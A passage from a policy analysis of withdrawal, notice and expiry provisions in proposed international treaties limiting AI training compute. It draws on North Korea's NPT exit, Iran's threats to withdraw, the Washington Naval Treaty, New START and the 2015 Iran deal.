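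Even if every exporter had a right of return, the right would cover only what the exporter had supplied or what the buyer had made with it. North Korea produced its plutonium in a reactor it had built itself, so a right of return would have recovered little of it. MIRI's exit clause is much broader and also covers chips that the departing state designed, made and paid for. That closes a gap in the nuclear proposals, but governments have hesitated for two decades over even the narrower demand.

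### Leaving during a war

Under the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, a withdrawing state that is party to an armed conflict when its notice period ends stays bound until the conflict is over. Finke notes the rule in the nuclear ban treaty but does not recommend it for AI, and none of the AI drafts includes it.

The rule exists because a ban on a weapon matters most when a state is tempted to use that weapon. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. They were at peace, so the rule did not delay them. Ukraine was at war and could not have left this way. It announced instead that it was suspending the treaty, and other parties disputed its right to do so.

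War would also strengthen the temptation to race for more powerful AI, which is a reason to copy the rule, but it would need narrower wording. American forces are often involved in conflicts abroad, so a broad rule might keep the United States in the agreement almost permanently. A military strike under the Protective Actions article could also start an armed conflict and so prolong the membership of the state it hit. Drafters could limit the rule to major wars between states and exclude those that begin with a Protective Action.

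### A small importer and a major host

Suppose a country that makes no chips has imported 2,000 H100s, worth about $62 million at the website draft's 2025 price, and keeps them in one monitored building. When it gives notice, inspectors already know what it has, because each member must file a register of its clusters. They can check the chips against that register and then watch workers pack them for shipment or destroy them, which might take weeks.

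The country would have some reason to complain, because the exit article offers no compensation and does not say whether the country still owns chips it sends abroad. But it would gain little by refusing to comply. Its 2,000 chips could reach the 10^24 ceiling in about twelve days at half speed, but it could not easily buy more, and sanctions from nearly every other country would hurt it. The exit article does not stop its citizens from using AI services hosted in member states, so cooperating would probably leave it better off than resisting.

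If the departing state hosts half of the world's AI computing power, the procedure fails when the state must remove or disable its chips. The earlier steps still work, because the state can give notice and inspectors can count the chips. The United States, which has more computing power than any other country, is the obvious example.

A million H100s draw about 700 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment, and the remaining members are unlikely to have that much spare capacity in suitable buildings. In practice, the departing state would have to destroy much of its own AI industry. Until it did, it would keep physical control of the chips, and inspectors could report a refusal but could not remove them. A state that stopped cooperating could therefore exceed the ceiling before its withdrawal took effect. Running at half speed, a million H100s could perform about 1,300 times as many operations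 in a month as the ceiling allows.

The enforcement measures would not make the procedure work. Under the revised draft, the Executive Council must find a violation before it can call for sanctions or order a member to give up hardware. The United States or China could block that finding, because the council works by consensus and the article on disputes does not require an accused member to stand aside. Other governments could impose sanctions on their own, but they would cut themselves off from half of the world's AI computing power, and their only other options would be sabotage or an attack on a nuclear-armed state.

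Scher would answer that superintelligence also endangers the country that builds it, so no well-informed government would want to leave and race. This belief may keep a superpower in the agreement while its leaders hold it, but a superpower would be most likely to withdraw after a change of leadership or new evidence had weakened that belief.

Scher and colleagues accept that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make effective and list stronger ones they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Chips could carry locks that stop them working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. Governments could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

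Locks, switches and hosting abroad would all give other states some control before a dispute began, which the exit clause does not. Locks seem safer than switches, because a locked chip would stop if no approval arrived, whereas a switch depends on a signal getting through. Both must resist tampering by a government that holds the hardware, and Scher says that current chips are not secure enough for that. Hosting abroad avoids the problem, but the owner would have to trust the host country not to seize the data centre without cause. Finke assumes that signatories will have no way to halt each other's AI development, and that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

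### Models and know-how

A chip can be in only one place, and an inspector can match its serial number to a list. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, so a state could hand over one copy and keep another. Inspecting the places it had declared could not prove that it had no copy elsewhere. Under Resolution 1887, a right of return can extend to plutonium made in an imported reactor. The closest equivalent for AI would be a model trained on imported chips, but a state that returned the file could still keep a copy.

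MIRI's exit article requires the state to show that it will be unable to deploy systems above the thresholds, but does not specifically mention weights. Taken literally, the requirement is already almost impossible to meet. Scher and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times the computation the ceiling allows. OpenAI has published the model's weights, and it can run on a single H100, which a departing state may keep. A workable certificate would have to cover the state's capacity to train new systems and to run dangerous ones on a large scale.

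Know-how is even harder to remove because it is largely in people's heads. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to the most advanced work. While a state is a member, the other members can interview its researchers and monitor where they work. Scher also proposes stopping experts from moving to non-members, as governments try to stop intelligence officers from defecting, but this does not help when the experts already live in the country that is leaving.

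Their knowledge would gradually make up for the missing chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of three each year. If a former member resumed research and kept up that pace, after three years it would need about one twenty-seventh of the computation to reach the same level. A certificate that was accurate on the day of exit would therefore become less reliable every year.

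The European Union's 2005 paper suggested examining whether the IAEA could continue safeguards indefinitely after a state had left. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative wanted these safeguards to cover scientific and technological information as well as equipment. Although inspectors cannot take knowledge back, they can watch the sites where people would use it. In MIRI's drafts, the departing state must cooperate only during the notice period. After that, the remaining members would depend mainly on satellites, spies and informants to learn whether the state was rebuilding.

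## North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It did so twice, in March 1993 and January 2003, and it tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Anyone who wants to copy Article X into an AI agreement has to deal with this case. The order of events matters because North Korea did much of the forbidden work before it left.

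### The inspection dispute and the first notice

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985. Its state news agency, KCNA (2003), later explained that the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of supplying nuclear technology. A new member has 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. North Korea took more than six years and blamed the delay on American nuclear weapons in South Korea.

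The safeguards agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992, and inspectors arrived in May. North Korea told them that it had separated plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes how the inspectors checked this by sampling the plutonium and the liquid waste, which should have matched if both came from the same operation. The samples matched neither each other nor North Korea's account of the fuel's history. The IAEA concluded that North Korea might have undeclared plutonium, but could not tell whether it amounted to grams or kilograms.

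The inspectors asked to visit two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to hold waste. They had briefly seen a building at one of them in September 1992, but later information indicated that it also had an underground level. North Korea replied that the sites were military and objected that the IAEA was relying on information from another country. On 9 February 1993, the IAEA requested access under the safeguards agreement's special inspection procedure. On 10 March, North Korea delayed the inspection, citing the American and South Korean military exercise Team Spirit and a "state of semi-war" at home.

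Two days later, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in words that closely follow Article X(1). It cited two events, the exercise and the IAEA's demand to inspect military sites, and called its decision a measure to defend its supreme interests. It said its position would stand until the United States stopped its nuclear threats and the IAEA's staff became impartial again. These conditions suggest that it had not firmly decided to leave, since it would otherwise have had little reason to set them.

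North Korea was in effect claiming that an international inspectorate had exceeded its powers. The claim was weak, because the safeguards agreement expressly allowed special inspections and did not exempt military sites. But under Article X(1), the departing state decides whether its reasons justify withdrawal.

Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, replied the same day that the safeguards agreement would stay in force throughout the three months' notice. On 16 March North Korea refused to receive inspectors anyway. The IAEA's Board of Governors found it in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply. The United Nations records the vote as 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

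### The suspended notice and the Agreed Framework

North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June 1993, after talks with the United States and one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. According to KCNA, the United States promised in a joint statement not to use or threaten force, including nuclear weapons, and the suspension would last for as long as North Korea saw fit.

The United States and North Korea did not settle North Korea's status under the treaty. North Korea claimed a "unique status" in which it owed the IAEA only enough access to keep monitoring equipment running. WISE, an anti-nuclear group, summed up this position as "out of the NPT until it's in". Western governments considered North Korea a full member that was refusing inspections. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, reported in December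 1993 that such limited visits no longer gave any meaningful assurance of peaceful use.

In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its small Yongbyon reactor so hastily that inspectors could not reconstruct the reactor's history. In June it left the IAEA, a separate step from leaving the treaty. A visit by former President Jimmy Carter that month calmed the crisis, and on 21 October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework.

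According to NTI, a research organization that works on nuclear risks, North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its graphite reactors and to "remain a party to the NPT". In return, an international consortium would supply two light-water reactors by 2003, and North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. North Korea had to comply fully with safeguards only after much of the reactor project was complete, but before the key nuclear components arrived.

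This timetable made another dispute likely. In 2000 the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to verify North Korea's original declaration. The consortium planned to deliver the first key components in mid-2005, so the inspectors had to begin by mid-2002. North Korea refused to discuss a programme of work and maintained that inspections were due only after it had received the turbines and generators.

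### The second announcement

On 16 October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. Du Preez and Potter (2003) report in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* that the officials later denied saying so. The consortium stopped the oil deliveries from December. North Korea then lifted the freeze, began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras on 22 December, and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. They had left by the end of the month, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*.

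On 10 January 2003 North Korea declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal (KCNA, *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, 2003). It reasoned that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Its ambassador in New York gave 11 January as the date of exit. The United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003) also records him saying that his country had no intention of making nuclear weapons and would regard sanctions as a declaration of war. According to Du Preez and Potter, the general view elsewhere was that a new three-month period had begun and that North Korea would leave on 10 April.

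### Whether North Korea is still a party

Nobody with the authority to decide whether North Korea's withdrawal is valid has done so. The IAEA reports that the treaty's parties, its three depositary governments (the United States, Britain and Russia) and the Security Council have issued no agreed statement on the withdrawal. It adds that it cannot decide the matter because it is not a party to the treaty. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate, which is a stronger claim than the IAEA's account supports.

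States that consider the withdrawal invalid argue, among other things, that North Korea miscounted its notice period. The Vienna Convention has a rule for revoking a notice but none for pausing one and resuming it later. If a state could pause a nearly expired notice for nine and a half years, it could leave overnight whenever it chose, and the other parties would lose the warning that the notice period exists to give them. North Korea's promise in 1994 to "remain" a party is also hard to reconcile with its claim to have been half outside the treaty since 1993.

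North Korea's claim that its withdrawal took effect immediately was false, but this may change only the date it left. Du Preez and Potter cite a letter of 10 January 2003 from North Korea to the Security Council's president and the treaty's parties, and the full three-month notice period had passed by that April. A government that denies North Korea ever left has to hold that the false claim made the whole notice void.

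Another argument against the withdrawal is that a state already in breach should not be able to escape by leaving. That may be a good principle, but Article X(1) doesn't make compliance a condition of withdrawal. A government can also dispute North Korea's stated reasons. In 2003 North Korea cited American threats of pre-emptive nuclear attack, which relate to the treaty's subject, and the IAEA's resolutions and the end of the oil shipments, which are harder to call extraordinary. This objection probably fails too, because the clause lets the withdrawing state judge its own reasons. The stronger legal case seems to be that North Korea left the treaty on 10 April 2003.

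The treaty's parties have avoided deciding whether North Korea is still a member. When they met in Geneva in the spring of 2003 to prepare for the next review conference, the chair, László Molnár of Hungary, kept North Korea's nameplate himself. The country was therefore neither seated as a member nor shown to have left, and no delegation had to vote on its status. Later chairs did the same. These meetings work by consensus, so asking for a ruling would probably have led to deadlock. In 2010 the review conference urged North Korea to return to the treaty, and the United Nations still includes the country in its list of parties, with a note that governments disagree about its status.

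### From the exit to the first test

The Security Council did almost nothing at first. China and Russia objected to it taking up the matter, and on 8 April 2003 China blocked a statement critical of North Korea. The Council met on 9 April, a day before the withdrawal took effect by the usual count, and its president told reporters that members had "expressed their concern". Du Preez and Potter note that the United States had helped to get the matter on the agenda but did not press for action. They also suspect that North Korea's talk of a declaration of war made members cautious.

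Negotiations among six countries followed. In September 2005 North Korea agreed to abandon its nuclear programme in exchange for aid and security guarantees, but on 9 October 2006 it carried out its first nuclear test. Five days later the Security Council adopted Resolution 1718, which banned trade in heavy weapons, luxury goods and material for the nuclear and missile programmes.

In the resolution, the Council demanded that North Korea "retract its announcement of withdrawal" and, in the next paragraph, that it "return to" the treaty. The first phrase suggests that North Korea had only announced its withdrawal, while the second suggests that it had already left. The Council did not need to settle the question, because it also ordered North Korea to give up its weapons and follow the rules that apply to NPT members. That order binds North Korea under the UN Charter whether or not it is still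 a party to the treaty, so the dispute over its status now has little practical effect.

North Korea has conducted six nuclear tests, most recently in September 2017. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *DPRK Announces NPT Withdrawal* gives an estimate of 40 to 50 warheads for November 2021. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the number at about 50 in January 2025, with enough material for up to 40 more.

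### The clause and the breakout

Article X(1) is an unlikely cause of the North Korean bomb. North Korea had probably made undeclared plutonium before its safeguards agreement entered into force. While almost everyone still considered it a member of the treaty, it refused a special inspection, destroyed the evidence in the reactor core and, if the American account is right, started a secret enrichment programme. Du Preez and Potter report that in 2003 it was widely believed to have enough plutonium for one or two weapons already. It also removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors before announcing its withdrawal, so it did not need the clause to get rid of them.

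The withdrawal clause may still have helped North Korea. Its safeguards agreement was due to lapse when it left the treaty, which gave it a legal argument for keeping inspectors out. It evidently valued that argument, since it constructed a theory that only one day of its notice period remained. But without the clause, it would most likely have done the same things in open violation of the treaty, since the Security Council had known of its non-compliance for ten years and had never imposed sanctions for it.

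### The notice period as time for bargaining

The two announcements make a useful comparison, because the clause and the country were the same.

| | 1993 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice given | 12 March | 10 January |
| Exit due | 12 June | 11 January by North Korea's count, 10 April by most others' |
| Inspectors | Refused on 16 March, later allowed limited visits | Already expelled |
| Formal talks with the United States before the exit date | Yes, ending in a joint statement | None |
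| Security Council | Called for compliance | Expressed concern |
| Outcome | Suspended with a day to spare | Not suspended |

In 1993 the deadline seems to have pushed the negotiators to reach agreement, which they did on day 91 of the 92-day notice period. The freeze that grew out of their talks kept the Yongbyon plutonium facilities shut for about eight years, but it did not stop the alleged enrichment programme or resolve the inspectors' original questions.

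By the usual count, other governments had as much time to respond in 2003 as in 1993, but they used it much less. The United States was preparing for war in Iraq, which also divided the Security Council, and North Korea complained that Washington would talk but not negotiate. The first formal talks began in Beijing on 23 April, almost two weeks after the notice period ended. Governments therefore used the notice period to negotiate only when both sides wanted a bargain. North Korea had signalled in 1993 that it wanted one. In 2003 it also offered to prove, through separate checks with the United States, that it was not making weapons, but by then each side believed that the other had broken their last bargain.

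### Sanctions and their effect

North Korea faced few consequences for the withdrawal itself. It lost the light-water reactors when the consortium suspended construction late in 2003 and later gave up the project. The Security Council imposed nuclear sanctions only in response to the nuclear test, 45 months after North Korea announced its withdrawal.

The sanctions eventually became severe. In 2016 and 2017, after further tests, the UN Security Council banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles and capped its imports of refined oil. The country's recorded exports fell by more than 80 per cent in 2018, and South Korea's central bank estimated that its economy shrank by about 4 per cent that year. Enforcement has since weakened. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions.

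North Korea was punished, but the sanctions failed to reverse what it had done. A government considering the same course would learn that sanctions may be severe, that they may come years later, and that it might keep its weapons. It is harder to tell whether the prospect of such sanctions has deterred others, since governments that stay in a treaty seldom announce that they considered leaving.

### The feared rush to leave

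In January 2003 a spokesman for the UN Secretary-General said, in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that no state had left the NPT in its 33 years. Du Preez and Potter warned that North Korea's exit could trigger others. They thought South Korea, Taiwan and Japan might reconsider nuclear weapons, but probably not soon, because the United States protected them. They worried more about what would follow if North Korea tested a weapon and the world responded weakly.

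Nearly 24 years after North Korea announced its withdrawal, no other state has given notice, even after North Korea's six nuclear tests, and several have joined the treaty. This is fairly strong evidence that one exit from the NPT need not lead to many others. But American alliances may have done more than the treaty to prevent further withdrawals. Japan and South Korea had American protection against North Korea, and most other members did not want nuclear weapons in the first place.

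### Iran's threats to leave

Iran has come closer than any other member to following North Korea out of the NPT. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations, and the next day Israel began bombing its nuclear and military sites. The United States joined on 22 June. Iran's foreign ministry said parliament was preparing a bill to leave the treaty. Parliament instead passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which made inspections much harder but left Iran in the treaty. Lawmakers raised withdrawal again in September, when European governments brought back earlier UN sanctions.

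The threats grew after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On 20 September a member of parliament, Hossein-Ali Haji Deligani, submitted an urgent proposal to withdraw, arguing that after two rounds of attacks membership brought Iran only harm. *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), a report in the Egyptian newspaper فيتو, also covers the response of Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee. He said that Iran would not leave, on instructions from higher officials, and that even announcing an exit could bring further harm. He himself thought Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon.

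That is one lawmaker's opinion, and Iran's government denies wanting a weapon. But the logic is the same as in North Korea's case. A state that gives notice of withdrawal warns its enemies before it has anything to deter them with, so a government that wants a bomb has good reason to build one before withdrawing.

By November, calls to reconsider membership had spread to the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, according to *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. On 23 November, Ebrahim Azizi, chair of parliament's national security committee, said that several withdrawal bills were registered and that parliament could act urgently once the country's leaders agreed. RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reported his statement and an earlier remark by Mohsen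 Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, that Iran might leave if the fighting resumed. The conflict was then in a lull but unsettled, and Iran had not given notice of withdrawal.

The status of inspections in Iran is also uncertain. Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) reported that in September Iran called routine inspections "materially impracticable" under attack. North Korea made much the same argument about a military exercise in March 1993, and Blix rejected it. Iran's argument is stronger because its nuclear sites were bombed. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported that in November Iran still affirmed a "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards when conditions allowed.

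The strikes have also given Iran better grounds for withdrawal than it had in 2020, because an attack on nuclear facilities is plainly related to the treaty's subject and a war plausibly jeopardizes a state's supreme interests. The governments that used force to keep Iran from a weapon also gave it more reason to want to leave. An AI agreement that allows attacks on data centres could have the same effect if members used that power against a state still in the agreement.

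### What carries over to AI

Other governments had 45 months between North Korea's announcement and its first nuclear test to hesitate, negotiate, fail and negotiate again. They might not have that much time under an AI agreement. Finke bases the notice period on a data centre taking four months to build, and at that pace a state could build eleven in 45 months, one after another. The Security Council first met on North Korea's withdrawal in 2003, 89 days after the announcement. In that time, a state building at Finke's pace would have completed almost three-quarters of its first data centre.

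These figures don't measure quite the same thing. North Korea already had a reactor and a stock of used fuel, and it may have delayed the test for political reasons, so 45 months is not how long it takes to make a bomb. Nor is four months how long it takes to develop a dangerous AI system, which also requires chips, researchers and a training run. But a state that already hosts large data centres would not need to build them, just as North Korea did not need to build a reactor, so the delay after it left an agreement would depend mainly on how long the training took.

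The sanctions of 2006 also followed an underground nuclear test that North Korea announced and seismometers around the world detected. An AI training run produces no such signal, and a government could keep the finished model secret. If other states waited for equally clear proof before acting, they might wait until someone had used the system.

Inspectors could tell in 1992 that North Korea had made a false declaration, because plutonium and its waste carry traces of how and when they were made. Inspectors who find a copied AI model have no comparable way to count the other copies. Du Preez and Potter feared that North Korea would sell plutonium or finished weapons, though any sale would have reduced its small stock. A state that left an AI agreement could spread a dangerous model more easily, because it would still have the original after selling a copy.

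AI looks easier to control than nuclear technology only in terms of supply. According to KCNA, North Korea chose graphite reactors because the technology was fairly simple and the country had its own uranium and graphite. A small state that left an AI agreement could not make advanced chips with simple technology and its own raw materials, so export controls would slow it far more than they slowed North Korea, unless it had stockpiled chips while it was a member.

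Much the same dispute over notice could arise under the draft AI agreements. MIRI's exit procedure relies on twelve months of cooperation between the departing state and the inspectors, but North Korea turned inspectors away four days after giving notice, when the treaty still bound it. The AI drafts set the length of the notice period but do not cover a state that suspends its notice. On North Korea's theory, a state could give notice under MIRI's terms, suspend it after eleven months with most of its chips still in place, and claim years later that only one month remained. Drafters could prevent this by adding a sentence stating that a suspended notice lapses and that any new one must run for the full period.

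## Fixed terms, renewal votes and limits that end when a condition is met

An end date releases all the parties at once, unlike a withdrawal such as North Korea's from the NPT, which left every other party bound. The AI drafts have broadly similar withdrawal clauses but differ on how long the limits should last.

### Four designs

Both versions of MIRI's agreement have unlimited duration, so the limits last until the members change them. Scher and colleagues hope the members will do so once AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest several possible signs of that, including a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) that has been solving problems for years, and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also mention strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project under global monitoring.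 These conditions appear in their report and not in the treaty articles, so meeting them would not automatically loosen the limits. In the revised version, the United States or China could still refuse to loosen them.

Scher and colleagues choose a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that leaders who sign up for a long halt can still shorten it later. This is a good argument for the members as a group, but a weaker one for a single government, which cannot shorten the halt alone and would have to withdraw.

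*A Narrow Path* proposes that its measures should hold for at least twenty years. A drafter could easily turn that minimum into an expiry date, and the treaty would then need a rule for what happens in year twenty.

Finke recommends a much shorter term of five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the compute limit. The conditions would address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the parties accepted them, the limit would rise in steps as AI developers and governments met the conditions. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any party could also leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice.

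Miotti and Wasil's limit has no end date, but under Article VI the agency may lift the limit if it has "compelling evidence" that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Cass-Beggs and others, which would prohibit AI development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

### What happens if the parties deadlock

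The two treaties have different defaults when the parties disagree. Suppose that five years after signing, the United States wants a higher ceiling, China does not, and neither will compromise. Under MIRI's revised text, the old ceiling stays in place. Under Finke's terms, the agreement apparently lapses unless the two governments agree to the two-year extension, leaving both countries free to train whatever they like.

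| Design | If the parties cannot agree | Who gains bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, revised version | The limits continue | The council member that prefers the existing limits |
| A fixed twenty-year moratorium | The limits continue until year 20, then lapse | Supporters of the limits at first, their opponents near the end |
| Finke | The agreement lapses after five years, or seven if extended | The government that least fears an unrestricted race |
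| Miotti and Wasil | The limits continue until the agency lifts or adjusts them | Whoever has most influence over the agency |

If a treaty lapses by default, each party compares a renewed treaty with no treaty, so the government that worries least about the risk has the most bargaining power. Finke assumes that the United States will remain about seven months ahead of China in AI. An American government that expected to win a race could therefore demand concessions for renewal, such as a higher ceiling or lighter inspections. It could not convincingly threaten to let the treaty lapse if it believed that superintelligence would kill Americans as well.

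If the limits continue by default, the more worried government has the advantage. It can ask for money, market access or a share in a joint project before it agrees to loosen them, and it has no reason to hurry. The limits may then outlast the risk, and everyone would forgo cures and economic growth that safe AI could have brought. A frustrated government can still withdraw, so the strength of this default depends on the withdrawal terms.

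The voting rule also affects how easily an agreement can be renewed or its limits changed. Finke's imagined agreement has 33 signatories, China and the 32 members of NATO. If renewal requires all of them, a small ally could withhold its consent until it is given a favour. Finke suggests that the parties could name a smaller group whose agreement is enough. In the earlier MIRI draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a majority of the council members present and voting can change the ceiling. Ten of the fifteen members make a quorum, so as few as six governments could raise the ceiling over American and Chinese objections.

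### The naval treaty and the NPT

The Washington Naval Treaty was to continue after 1936 unless one of its five parties gave notice to end it, which Japan did on 29 December 1934. Japan had accepted a battle fleet three-fifths the size of the British or American one, and by the 1930s its navy would no longer tolerate this. The notice obliged the five powers to hold a conference, which opened in London a year later, but Japan walked out when the others refused it parity. Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker successor in March 1936.

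Japan and Britain both began preparing to build new battleships before the treaty ended. Japan's naval staff was already planning the Yamato class in the autumn of 1934, before Japan gave notice. These battleships displaced more than 60,000 tons, against the treaty's limit of 35,000. Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was allowed to. It had obeyed the ban on new construction and kept its ships within the old size limit, but it had designed and ordered them while the ban was still in force.

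The fixed term postponed the race in battleships for about fourteen years, a considerable success. But the treaty ended just as relations among the parties were getting worse, which its drafters could not have foreseen in 1922. Its record supports using a fixed term to gain time, but not the hope that parties will renew the limits when they most need them.

The NPT had a different renewal rule and a much better result. Several governments would not accept a permanent treaty in 1968, so Article X(2) set an initial term of 25 years. A conference would then decide, by a majority of the parties, whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". Article X(2) did not list ending the treaty as an option, and no single government could block the decision.

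When the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April 1995 to decide how long to extend it, the nuclear powers and their allies wanted an indefinite extension. Indonesia and some other non-aligned states preferred a series of 25-year terms, which would have let them demand progress on disarmament at each renewal. Canada collected signatures for the indefinite extension from more than 100 of the 178 parties. Because a majority clearly supported it, the conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, had the conference adopt the extension without a vote on 11 May.

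The states without nuclear weapons received concessions in return. The conference strengthened the review process, called for a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and endorsed a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Governments finished negotiating the test ban in 1996, but it has not entered into force, and the Middle East zone does not exist. Once the treaty was permanent, the states that wanted these measures could no longer withhold renewal to get them.

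An AI agreement could copy this rule by setting a first term, after which a majority of members would choose a longer or shorter extension. That would let smaller members bargain without giving any of them a veto. It would work less well on a superpower, because a majority vote cannot keep the United States or China in an agreement that allows withdrawal. In 1995 the United States and Russia both wanted the treaty to last, and the extension would have meant little if either had opposed it.

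### New START

New START came into force on 5 February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It would expire after ten years unless the two governments agreed to extend it, which they could do by up to five years.

In 2020 the first Trump administration used the treaty's approaching end date to seek a broader deal that would include China and freeze all warheads, including those the treaty did not cover. In October Russia offered to accept a one-year freeze along with a one-year extension, but the two sides did not agree on how to verify the freeze. President Biden took office in January 2021 and accepted the full five-year extension without new conditions. The governments completed it two days before the treaty would have lapsed. The end date had prompted a Russian offer, but the treaty survived mainly because the American election came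 in time for a new president to extend it.

The treaty allowed only one extension. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, ending the exchange of data, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. Before the extended treaty expired, President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump preferred to let the treaty lapse and said days beforehand, "We'll just do a better agreement" (Averre, 2026, *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*).

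New START expired on 5 February 2026. Woolf (2026) writes in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* that this left the United States and Russia with no legally binding restrictions on their nuclear forces. Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked, in their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*. In July, Woolf still saw no negotiations on a successor. After the six months ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* that Washington was refusing dialogue under present conditions.

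Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in September that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would be long and meticulous (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear risks in Shenzhen on 19 November, with results that the Associated Press described as modest (*Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). China has little reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. The three governments planned further discussions (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

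Neither side is known to have rushed to deploy large numbers of extra warheads in the first ten months after the treaty ended. But the treaty had never limited warheads in storage, and both countries have a reserve they could add to existing missiles. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, told RIA Novosti in July that the United States had confirmed it was ready to use its reserve and to refit some bombers for nuclear weapons. His account is partisan, since he was blaming Washington for the treaty's end. A limit on AI training would leave a similar reserve if it allowed both countries to keep adding chips.

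An earlier lapse was much less serious. The first START treaty expired in December 2009, and the two countries had no treaty limit on deployed launchers until its successor took effect fourteen months later. They had promised to act in the spirit of the old treaty while they finished the new one, and they did. Both governments wanted a successor in 2009, whereas in 2026 they could not agree on which countries it should include. A lapse therefore seems fairly safe between parties that are close to a deal, but they are also the least likely to need an end date to make them negotiate.

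### Staged expiry and early review

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers had several end dates. A United Nations arms embargo would end after five years and restrictions on missiles after eight. Limits on the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, would begin to ease after about ten years. Limits on the level of enrichment and the uranium stockpile would last fifteen years, and some monitoring would last twenty-five. Iran's duties under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would continue after that.

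Staging keeps the limits from all ending on the same day. It also gives the restricted state a reason to comply, because each step eases its restrictions. But critics in the United States and Israel saw the dates as a schedule for an Iranian bomb, and President Trump named them among his reasons for leaving the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. The main limits collapsed before they were due to expire, so the deal is poor evidence of what happens when such dates arrive, but it shows that distant end dates can weaken political support for an agreement from the start.

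The deal also provided that if a participant complained that Iran was seriously violating its commitments, the earlier UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the return of the old sanctions, although they could have vetoed new ones. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, less than two months before it was due to expire, and the sanctions returned in September. Iran, Russia and China dispute that this was lawful.

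Drafters of an AI agreement could use the same device. A higher compute limit could last one year at a time and revert to the old level unless both the United States and China voted to keep it. Governments would be less afraid to try raising the limit, because either country could restore the old one without the other's consent. Restoring the old limit would not remove models already trained under the higher one.

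The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada separates the renewal decision from the end date. It entered into force on 1 July 2020 for sixteen years, with a first joint review due on 1 July 2026. If all three countries confirm that they want to continue, a new sixteen-year term begins. If any of them declines, the agreement stays in force until 2036 and the three must meet every year to reconsider renewal. Any country can also withdraw on six months' notice.

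A refusal in year six therefore leaves ten years to change course. Refusing also lets a government keep its partners anxious about their investments every year, which hurts the strongest economy least. The long gap between the vote and the expiry is useful for AI because the dangerous preparations take place during that gap.

### The end-date problem

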